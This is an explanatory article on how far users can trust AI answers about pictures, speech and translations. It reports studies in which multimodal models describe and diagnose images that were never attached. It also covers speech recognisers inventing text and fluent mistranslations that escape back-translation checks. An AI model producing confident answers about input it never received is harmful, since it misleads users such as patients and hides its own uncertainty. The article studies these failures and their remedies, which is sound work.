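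A failed upload leaves the model with no picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study published in March, tested how models respond in this situation by sending them 200 questions about pictures with no picture attached. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The question set, written for the study and named Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, birds, handwriting and licence plates.

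GPT-5 judged the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of such replies. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. The researchers then added an instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence in the data. Most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%, although the instruction might be expected to make a model notice that there was no such evidence.

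The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number in one reply and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd in another. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting detail. A user who saw only one of these two replies would miss the contradiction that showed something was wrong.

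Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as false details added to material that the model has. Under the broader definition of hallucination as any content that the input or the facts do not support, a mirage is one type of hallucination. A mirage can even be true, since a model that never received an X-ray may still guess the diagnosis correctly.

The researchers sent their questions through the interfaces that software developers use, and found that ordinary chat apps acknowledged a missing picture more often. However, adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the mirage rate in the chat apps to a level similar to that of the developer interfaces. Someone who forgets to attach a photograph is therefore probably safer than the main reported rate suggests. The risk is greater when an app's software indicates that a file is attached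 but fails to deliver it to the model.

Asadi and colleagues also looked at which diagnoses a model invents. They told Gemini 3 Pro that a picture was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the picture and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of picture, including a skin mole and a chest X-ray. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies that named a disease far outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

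If the photograph of the mole failed to upload, the man might therefore read that he has melanoma. That would frighten him, but he would probably then see a doctor, who could examine the actual mole. A reassuring mirage could do more harm because it gives him no reason to see one. In one published example, GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality.

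All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Asadi and colleagues saw no steady improvement across versions, and some newer versions had higher average rates than the ones they replaced. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models in June. Its test of 19,004 samples included blank and unrelated pictures, so the rates are not directly comparable with those from Phantom-0.

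### How much accuracy survives without pictures

Developers usually support claims about a model's vision with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures from six of these and gave the questions to four models. They defined the mirage score as the share of a model's usual accuracy that remains:

*mirage score* = (accuracy without pictures ÷ accuracy with pictures) × 100%

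MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score on MicroVQA is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71%.

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without pictures. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top. For every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them.

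The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses, which makes it look more alarming than it should on some benchmarks. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical images, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the images and 50% without them, by guessing, would still have a mirage score of 67%, even though it had learned nothing from the wording of the questions.

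But luck can't explain everything. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading multimodal model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it couldn't see the X-rays, it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options. The radiologists had not had this kind of practice, so the result is evidence about the benchmark rather than about skill in reading X-rays.

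Telling a model that a picture is missing can lower its accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that a model draws on hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had a picture, but not when it is openly guessing. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the difference could have a simpler cause, since almost any added instruction can change a model's answers.

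They also propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. Doing this for three models on MicroVQA left 240 of the 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of these correctly with the images, which is no better than picking at random from five options. The remaining questions are unusually hard, because the cleaning removes questions that models guessed correctly as well as those with leaked answers, and keeps questions whose wording misleads models. The low score therefore doesn't mean the images were useless to GPT-5.1.

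### When the upload succeeds

Users whose photographs upload correctly could dismiss most of these findings. They could argue that the models' scores without pictures show that the test questions were badly written, and that mirages are a risk only when an upload fails.

Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. The product photographs are stronger evidence that they do, because every picture came with the same prompt, which gave no hint of what the picture showed. GPT-4.1 could not have identified 98.5% of the products in good photographs without using the photographs. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the Stanford results as a sign that current models don't understand the visual world and that many jobs requiring such understanding are probably safe for now. The benchmark scores alone can't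 support so broad a conclusion, because they show only what models can do without a picture.

Lay users rarely send a picture with a neutral prompt. Someone who sends a photograph of a mole may add that it has darkened since last summer, which already suggests an answer. The model could then produce a plausible warning while making little use of the photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this directly from the reply. It therefore compares replies given with and without the image, and treats the result as only an indirect sign. The user could ask again without the photograph, but even if the two replies agree, the model may have used the photograph properly the first time and reached the same conclusion.

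Tests with the wrong picture give more direct evidence, because the model does receive a picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) tested 1,000 questions, each with the right picture, a black one, a wrong picture from the same field and a wrong picture from another field. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the picture supported the question 37.5% of the time when the wrong picture came from the same field, such as a different chest X-ray, and 23.7% of the time when it came from another field.

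Someone who selects the wrong photograph from a phone's gallery is in the same position. A successful upload therefore doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on the picture. These rates don't show how often a model fails to use the right picture, which is the case that matters to most users.

### Why ignoring the picture can cost little in training

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers train these models. The training software gives the model a picture *V* and a question *Q*, and penalises it according to how little probability it assigned to the recorded answer *A*. The lowest average penalty that a model can reach equals the uncertainty that remains about the answer. For a model that uses the picture, this is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty once both the question and the picture are known. For a model that ignores the picture, it is *H*(*A* | *Q*),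 the uncertainty given the question alone. The difference is the price of ignoring the picture:

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is how much information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. This amount is small when the question's wording already makes the answer predictable.

Suppose a training set pairs many X-rays with the question of whether they show a fracture, and the X-ray always shows the answer. If the answers are evenly split between yes and no, a model that ignores the X-rays receives an extra penalty of 1 bit per question, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If 95% of the answers are "no", the extra penalty is only about 0.29 bits. These numbers are made up, but in general, the more lopsided the answers, the smaller the penalty for learning them without the pictures.

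A cheap model won't necessarily ignore the picture. Ahmed and colleagues argue that models tend to ignore pictures because developers start from a language model already trained on a lot of text. That model can predict many answers well from the question alone, which leaves little error for training to correct by using the image. The effect varies by subject. Across the ten fields they studied, having the right picture raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

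Ordinary training pairs each question with the picture it is about, so the model is never trained on questions whose picture is missing or mismatched, and is never penalised for making up an answer to one. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesise that in such cases it answers as if it had received the most likely picture for the question. People tend to collect medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely picture often shows disease. This would explain the invented melanomas. The hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers have not proved it.

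### Teaching a model to decline

TIDE, the remedy in the October paper, has two stages. The first trains the projector, the small network that passes image vectors to the language model, to match a question with its correct picture rather than incorrect ones. The second trains the language model on each question four times. The model should give the recorded answer when shown the correct picture, and reply that it can't answer from this image when shown a black picture or either kind of wrong picture.

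The researchers trained ten open models this way, some of them more than once, producing 15 versions. When the picture was black or wrong, the models answered as if it supported the question 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| What the model received | What it did wrong | Before | After |
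|---|---|---|---|
| **A black picture** | Answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| **A wrong picture from another field** | Answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| **A wrong picture from the same field** | Answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| **The right picture** | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback, which varied widely between runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate of unsupported answers fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of questions that came with the right picture and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. A lay user can at least see a needless refusal. The cook can then take another picture or ask someone, whereas he may never notice an unsupported answer. But an assistant that declined nearly half of his questions despite good photographs would be of little use to him.

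Including wrong pictures in the training was essential to reducing unsupported answers. Extra training on right pictures alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black pictures taught the model to decline questions about them, but it still answered 91.6% of the time when the picture was wrong. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right picture left the overall rate of unsupported answers at 77.3%. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" in general hasn't necessarily learned to check whether the picture matches the question.

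Larger models did somewhat better before any such training. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate was 45.0% for the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 28.1% for the one with 72 billion. The true rates are probably lower throughout, because people who labelled a sample of the replies found that the automatic judge had counted too many as unsupported. The ten models were also open and mostly of modest size, so the results don't show how the newest commercial chat models behave or whether their developers already use similar training.

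Developers can also add a filter without changing the model. Miah and colleagues use a separate network to measure how well the picture matches the question, and the system withholds the answer if the match is poor. The filter alone cut mirage rates to 7.5%, and combining it with other checks cut them to between 5.9% and 7.2%. Simply instructing a model to abstain is less effective. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the instruction reduced unsupported answers to 7.0%, close to the 6.0% of one trained version. However, the instructed model declined 38.0% of questions with the right picture, compared with 29.2% for the trained version.

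The trained models also refused to answer more often as the researchers blurred the right picture. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals rose from 29.2% to 63.0%. Refusing would help the cook if the blur had made the label unreadable, but sighted people can often still read the blurred labels in the product photographs, and the test didn't separate readable pictures from unreadable ones.

Models trained to reject wrong pictures still have the most trouble with ones from the same field, especially chest X-rays, which look much alike. If a clinic's software attached another patient's X-ray to a question, even a model with this training might describe it as the right one. A patient who can't read X-rays would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

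## Spoken questions and spoken answers

A woman tells a chat model that her stomach pain has been intense for the last two hours, but the app's speech recogniser writes "two days". The language model receives a clear, grammatical question about pain that has lasted two days, and answers it. If the app doesn't show the transcript, she can notice the error only if the answer mentions how long the pain has lasted, which an answer like "Make an appointment with your doctor this week" does not.

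She can catch this error without medical knowledge because she knows what she said. Reading a transcript of her own question is therefore one of the few checks a lay user can do as well as an expert. It works best when one program transcribes the question and another answers from the transcript, because a model that processes the sound directly may have mistaken "hours" for "days" even when the transcript on her screen is right.

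Some dictation tools also use a language model to tidy a spoken request before sending it. The tidying can change the meaning even if the recogniser got every word right. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* that the speaker may not proofread what the tool sends.

### Small transcription errors with large effects

Developers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

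*word error rate* = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person said. "The pain has been really intense for the last two hours" has 11 words, so transcribing "hours" as "days" gives an error rate of about 9%. In a 200-word account with no other errors, the same mistake gives a rate of 0.5%. Leaving out an "um" instead would give the same rate.

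Behling (2026) notes in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. Behling proposes a separate error rate for a fixed list of 19,373 medical terms, such as drugs and symptoms. This would reveal a swapped drug, but probably not a wrong time or an omitted "not", because those are ordinary words.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter. They mixed background noise into recordings of 272 simulated medical consultations and transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser. A language model then turned each transcript into a medical note. The model and its instructions stayed the same, so any difference between the notes came from the sound.

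The mildest level of noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of unsafe notes rose from 13.6% to about 27%. A note counted as unsafe if it contained a major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient. GPT-5.2 judged this by comparing the notes with facts that physicians had checked. When the noise was other people talking, 66.9% of the notes were unsafe even at the mildest level.

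In one published example, a patient who can walk three or four flights of stairs is transcribed as able to walk three or four steps. In another, the transcript drops the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash". With office and traffic noise, the model's rating of how urgently the patient needed care matched the rating from the clean recording more than 90% of the time, so someone who looked only at the rating would have seen little sign of transcription errors.

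The researchers also tried a safeguard that removed important claims unless the model could support them with an exact quotation from the transcript. It cut the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% at the highest level of office and traffic noise. The safeguard can remove a symptom that the language model made up, but it keeps "two days" because those words are in the transcript.

Clinicians who use note-taking software report errors of this kind too. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), 18.5% of their safety-related feedback concerned medication, including wrong names and doses. Some of these errors may have come from the language model rather than the speech recogniser. The clinicians had medical training and had taken part in the conversations, so they were much better placed than a lay user to notice the errors.

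### Invented passages in transcripts

Speech recognisers sometimes write sentences that nobody said, much as a multimodal model may describe a picture it never received. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through the speech recogniser Whisper twice in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tended to change between runs, so the researchers looked for differences between each recording's two transcripts and checked them by hand.

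One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript of the recording added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. On average, 1.4% of transcripts contained invented text. The researchers classed 38% of these as harmful because they added things such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or false web addresses. The true rate was probably higher, since the method compared two transcripts of each recording and missed any invention that was the same in both.

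The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Inventions were more likely in recordings with a larger share of non-speech, which is common when a speaker pauses often. Suppose a man asks a chat model to summarise a recording of his father's hospital appointment. His father has aphasia, and the recogniser fills one of his pauses with an illness. The son wasn't there, so nothing in the summary makes him doubt it. He could find the invention by listening to the recording, which takes no medical training but would take up the time he hoped to save.

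Whisper improved during the study, and in December 2023 it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had previously done so. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable inventions from the same recordings. However, the researchers had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show that the other services never invent text. The problem became more widely known in October 2024, when Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described it.

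Whisper is still widely used and still invents text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that its large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. Zolkepli tested this version on clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Whisper wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room tone (the faint background noise of an empty room), 97.0% of 600 music clips, and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

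Other measurements of large-v3 on non-speech audio differ widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues found a rate of 40.3% in 2025. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found 86.88% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The studies used different sounds, and the rate also depends on what counts as an invention. If a lone full stop counts, Whisper failed on all of Zolkepli's clips.

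Few people send a chat model a recording of an empty room, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Zolkepli also searched existing collections of recordings for clips where a recogniser repeated itself at length or wrote words when nobody was speaking. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from noisy YouTube videos, 2.94% of clips from meetings and 0.01% of clips of carefully read speech. Testing only on clean recordings will therefore make the problem look very small.

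Newer recognisers show the same contrast. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise-only files. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of at most 0.014% on English speech, but the rate reached 1.8% for one model when speakers mixed languages.

Training a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, which its developers trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases that a voice actually said, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both non-speech audio and synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken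 phrases, though it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice. Zolkepli built both the training data and the test, so these results need independent confirmation.

Asking another model to find the inventions is not very reliable either. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), GPT-4o mini detected 62.6% of them, but only 30.1% of its warnings were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 35.7%. These are older models, and the researchers got better results when they gave a newer one a list of Whisper's typical inventions.

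### Does speaking lower the accuracy of the answer?

A model may answer a spoken question less accurately than the same question typed, even if the recording is clear. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four small language models to process sound, each in two ways, to make eight speech models. On spoken questions, these scored 25% lower on average than the original models did on typed ones. The researchers attributed a drop of 8.79% to the extra training, which also made the models worse at typed questions, and a drop of 16.46% to the difference between speech and text.

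Some commercial models show no such loss. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants in conversations where the user interrupts, for example to correct an email address. It gave 15 model configurations the same 428 interruptions, once with the user's words as synthetic speech and once as text. Another model judged whether each reply moved the task forward better than a reply from GPT-4o Audio, and whether it handled the interruption properly.

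Six configurations of Google's Gemini scored within 2 percentage points of their text results when given speech, on both measures. Nine configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored about 8 points lower with speech than with text on the first measure and 6 points lower on the second. None of the 15 did better with speech. The comparison excluded OpenAI's models because those models didn't accept text-only input.

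The conversations were in English and the speech was synthetic, so the result may not hold for someone talking in a noisy kitchen. Accents could matter too. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and found that it did slightly but not significantly worse than with the company's standard voices.

People also phrase questions differently when they speak. Hu and colleagues studied this without recordings, by rewriting questions from six tests to resemble speech or the output of dictation software. For comparison, they added typing errors to the original questions. Five fairly small open models answered both versions. In arithmetic and programming, accuracy was 6–7 points lower with the speech-like versions than with the typing errors. On multiple-choice questions there was no clear difference.

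Removing "um" and "like" from the speech-like questions didn't help. Compression, where software shortens a rambling question into textbook form, did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of arithmetic problems. Some of the shortening changed the question's meaning, which explains only part of the loss. A small language model did the rewriting, so better dictation software may preserve more of the meaning.

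The gap can also vary greatly within one model. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-Omni on the same questions as text and as speech. The last four rows of the table show the separate parts of the reasoning test, which the researchers reran with different settings.

| Task | Correct when typed | Correct when spoken |
|---|---|---|
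| **General knowledge** | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| **Reasoning, overall** | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Following a chain of claims about who tells the truth | 89.6% | 52.0% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 64.8% | 56.8% |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Following directions | 58.0% | 58.0% |

Most of the overall loss in reasoning came from the chains of claims. When the speech was transcribed first, the overall reasoning score rose from 59.9% to 67.4%, but the general knowledge score fell from 70.2% to 59.2%. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of transcription errors from the effect of changes in the questions' layout.

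They also looked inside the model to see where its processing of the spoken and typed questions diverged. Qwen2.5-Omni processes its input in 28 successive steps, called layers. The internal values for the two versions became similar in the middle layers, but in the last six the model separated the right answer from the wrong ones differently for each version. A model can therefore represent a spoken question much like a typed one and still answer it differently.

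The difference between the two scores also understates how many answers changed. Of 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only when they were typed and 107 correctly only when they were spoken. Whether the answer was right therefore depended on the input format for about a third of the questions, although the two scores differed by only about 13 points.

Models do better with speech than with text when the sound itself carries information, such as a sarcastic tone. Hsu and colleagues tested models on 2,420 questions from a test where stress, pauses or emotion can affect the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone, and another open model, MiniCPM-o, scored 26.9 points higher. Part of this advantage came from how the models formatted their answers rather than from tone.

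The accuracy gap between spoken and typed questions thus depends on the model and the task. Users who don't know how well their model handles speech can type questions that involve several steps of reasoning. But if they want to know how someone sounded, a typed transcript would leave out the audio the model needs to answer.

### What a listener loses

If an app reads an answer aloud without showing the text, the listener can't reread or search it. This makes contradictions like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment harder to catch, because the listener has to remember the first figure when they hear the second.

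Sources are also harder to check when the answer is spoken. A spoken answer can include the name of a web page, but the listener then has to find it. Few listeners are likely to do so, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' study didn't even click on the links they were shown.

People often say "mm-hm" to show that they are following, but a voice assistant may treat this as an interruption, and the listener may then miss part of the answer. In Tang and colleagues' test, the right response was to carry on from exactly where the assistant had stopped. OpenAI's models did this only 7–31% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so 62–68% of the time, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so only 13–32% of the time.

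Some of these failures, such as repeating a sentence, would only waste time. But in one example, the assistant moves on to a different part of the task. If it did this halfway through a list of warnings about a medicine, the listener might never hear the rest. A reader would at least see an unfinished list on the screen.

### What a voice adds

Written answers express doubt mainly through words such as "probably". When listening, people also use pace, pitch and pauses to judge whether a speaker is sure. A pharmacist who is guessing may hesitate, but a synthetic voice can deliver a guess as smoothly as a fact. In the Thinker–Talker design, nothing requires the Talker to match its tone to the chance that the answer is right.

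OpenAI raised this concern in its August 2024 system card for GPT‑4o, warning that hallucinations can lead to misplaced trust and that a humanlike voice might make the problem worse. It had not measured this effect. Outside testers also got the model to repeat false information aloud, and some worried that people would find such information more persuasive in speech, especially in an emotional or emphatic voice.

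OpenAI tested how far GPT‑4o's voice could change political preferences in a study with more than 3,800 people in U.S. states without a close Senate race. Participants listened to an audio clip of the AI or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human ones. A week later, the effects of the AI clips and conversations were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk for persuasion and the model's text as medium risk.

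These results count against the idea that GPT‑4o's voice was unusually persuasive, but they don't show whether people believe an answer more readily when they hear it than when they read it. OpenAI compared the AI's voice with human voices and tested text with a different method, so the two risk ratings aren't directly comparable. Changing a political preference is also different from accepting a wrong answer about a medicine.

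To test how voice affects reliance, researchers would have to give people the same answers, some right and some wrong, either in writing or aloud, and record which ones they accept. If listeners accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers than readers did, the voice would have raised their trust without helping them tell right from wrong. A third group that heard the answers and saw the text would help separate the effect of the voice from the effect of being unable to reread.

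## Judging a translation without knowing the language

People use chat models both to read foreign texts and to write to others in languages they don't know. Suppose a man in Leeds receives a letter in Polish about his late aunt's flat and wants to read it in English. The woman with the COVID-19 notice wants to send an English text in Spanish. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) call her task outbound translation in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* ("MT" stands for machine translation). The man knows only the target language and the woman knows only the source language, so they can notice different errors.

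### Reading a foreign text and sending one

The man in Leeds can see when the English is garbled. He also knows something about his aunt's affairs, so he would be suspicious if the letter mentioned her three flats when she rented one. But if the translation asks for £900 where the Polish has £90, the sentence still reads well, and he may decide to pay and bear the cost himself.

The woman wouldn't notice if the Spanish text were gibberish. Her neighbour would, but he doesn't have the English notice, so he couldn't tell if a clear sentence gave the wrong number of days to stay at home. Her decision would harm him, and she might never find out.

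Back-translation is useful only to the sender. If the man had his English letter translated back into Polish, he wouldn't be able to read the result. Ki and colleagues make the same point about their experiment, which tested only people who knew the source language.

### Why fluent wording is a poor sign of faithful meaning

Researchers judge a translation by its fluency (how well formed it is in the target language) and its adequacy (how much of the original's meaning it carries over). Anyone who reads the target language can judge fluency from the translation alone, but judging adequacy requires comparing it with the original. For example, "Stay at home for five days" is fluent English even if the original instruction was fifteen.

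A language model can also produce a fluent mistake because of how it chooses words. Write *x* for the source sentence and *y* for a possible translation. The model favours translations with a high probability given the source, *P*(*y* | *x*), and Bayes' rule splits this into parts:

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = log *P*(*y*) + log *P*(*x* | *y*) − log *P*(*x*)

The first term on the right measures how ordinary *y* is as a sentence in the target language. The second measures how well *y* accounts for the source sentence. The third is the same for every candidate. A very ordinary sentence can therefore score higher than a more faithful one if its gain in the first term outweighs its loss in the second. The model doesn't calculate these terms separately, but the equation shows why its mistakes tend to read well.

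*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of mistranslation. The Spanish sentence "Había varias pantallas chicas" means "There were several small screens", but the translation reads "There were several girls in glasses." "Chicas" can mean either "small" or "girls", and nothing in the English suggests that the original was about screens. Another translation reads "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should be "tree". This error is obvious, but a reader looking for white speakers would probably still find them.

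Readers use fluency as a cue when judging a translation. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fluency errors lowered people's trust in a translation more than errors in meaning did. The cue was more useful with older translation programs, which often produced broken sentences when they failed.

### What knowing the source language changes

Xiao and colleagues tested 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. They read four of her messages, each with an English translation, and rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message, rated their confidence, and learned whether they had chosen correctly.

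The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained the same type of error, which the researchers assigned at random. Some visitors saw broken English that didn't affect the choice of picture. Others saw fluent English with a wrong meaning, which was either harmless or pointed to the wrong picture. Whether a mistranslation matters depends on the decision someone makes with it. For example, the "girls in glasses" sentence was used in both the harmless and misleading versions. In the harmless version, the correct picture showed women in glasses on screens. In the misleading version, the correct picture showed framed screens, and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses.

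| | No Spanish (63 people) | Some Spanish (353) | High proficiency (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticed broken English** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Noticed fluent English with a wrong meaning** | No | No | Yes |
| **Chose less accurately after a misleading translation** | Yes | Yes | No |

Some knowledge of Spanish was not enough to protect people from a fluent mistranslation, which matters because someone who remembers a little school Spanish may feel able to check a notice. The result for people with no Spanish is more surprising, since they could have noticed the broken sentences from the English alone, as English speakers did in an earlier check of the materials. However, "no" in the table means only that the researchers found no statistically clear difference, and only about 21 people without Spanish and 12 with high proficiency saw each of the three types of error.

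In the study's statistical model, the main effect of a misleading translation was to cut the odds of choosing the right picture by about 89%. Someone who would otherwise choose correctly 90% of the time would do so only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the type of error had no clear effect on confidence, so readers who check a translation only when they feel unsure may never check the ones that mislead them.

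Visitors who saw misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, probably because they had just learned they had chosen wrongly. Comparing the texts didn't make up for not knowing Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on bad translations because they couldn't assess them, rather than because they believed them.

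At the end, visitors rated how willing they were to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after broken English. These differences are small, so visitors were about as willing to use the translator again after a harmless error as after one that sent them to the wrong place. The man in Leeds would not be told that he had misunderstood the letter, so a fluent error might not lower his trust at all.

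### How back-translation can hide an error

Back-translation gives the sender an English version she can read. If it differs from her original, she knows that one of the two translations went wrong, but even if it matches, the Spanish may still be wrong.

One of the museum sentences shows how this can happen. Suppose a Spanish speaker wants to send it to an English-speaking friend:

1. She writes "Vi una historia cobrar vida", meaning that she saw a story come to life.
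2. The model translates this as "I saw history come to life." This is wrong, because "historia" can mean "story" or "history" and the model picked the wrong one.
3. She has the English translated back and gets "Vi la historia cobrar vida."
4. She compares the two Spanish sentences. Only "una" has changed to "la", and she reads "la historia" as "the story", so she sends the English.

The translation in step 2 comes from Xiao and colleagues, and the back-translation is made up, though it is an ordinary way to put that English sentence into Spanish. The error disappears because the same Spanish word covers both meanings. The user sees only whether the texts match, which leaves four possibilities:

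| | The back-translation is faithful | The back-translation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The translation is good** | The texts match, and she rightly sends it | The texts may differ, and she holds back a good translation |
| **The translation is bad** | The texts differ, and she rightly holds it back | The texts may match, and she sends a bad translation |

Step 3 is arguably faithful, since "la historia" is correct Spanish for "history". If so, an error can stay hidden even when the second translation is perfect, because the original wording was ambiguous.

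The English word "search" is similarly ambiguous. In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered a car search that followed a traffic stop. The trooper had used Google Translate on his phone to ask the Spanish-speaking driver for permission. Quartz's *A US court rejected Google Translate as a means of providing consent* quotes part of the exchange. Asked whether he understood, the driver said "No, how?" The trooper typed again, and the driver answered "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes."

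*"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, has the subheading "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The usual Spanish verb for searching a car is "registrar". "Buscar" usually means "look for", so the question literally means "Can I look for the car?" An officer who got that sentence when he had the Spanish translated back into English would see the problem. But "buscar" is also commonly translated as "search", and then he would get his own question back word for word, "Can I search the car?"

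The court found that the government had not proved consent and refused to excuse the search on the ground of good faith, according to *Officer's attempt to use Google Translate to get consent to search car*, a summary of the ruling. The translation error could therefore hurt both sides, since the driver may not have agreed to the search and the prosecution lost its argument that he had.

The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or a destination. An officer can check a name against a driving licence, but he can't check a "yes" if he doesn't know what question the driver heard. Interpreters testified that Google Translate worked word for word and couldn't take context into account. Current language models do use context, so they are more likely to produce "registrar", but an officer who doesn't know Spanish still couldn't tell which verb the model had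 used.

### Quality estimation and back-translation in a hospital

In quality estimation, a program trained on people's ratings of translations compares the source with the translation and scores the translation. It doesn't need a correct version to compare against, and the user doesn't need to know the target language. However, she can't check the score any more than she could check the translation, whereas a back-translation lets her use her own knowledge of what the text should mean.

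Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023). They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions into Chinese, deliberately including some that were likely to be mistranslated. Bilingual physicians judged that 15 translations conveyed the meaning and 13 did not, and rated how dangerous each error was.

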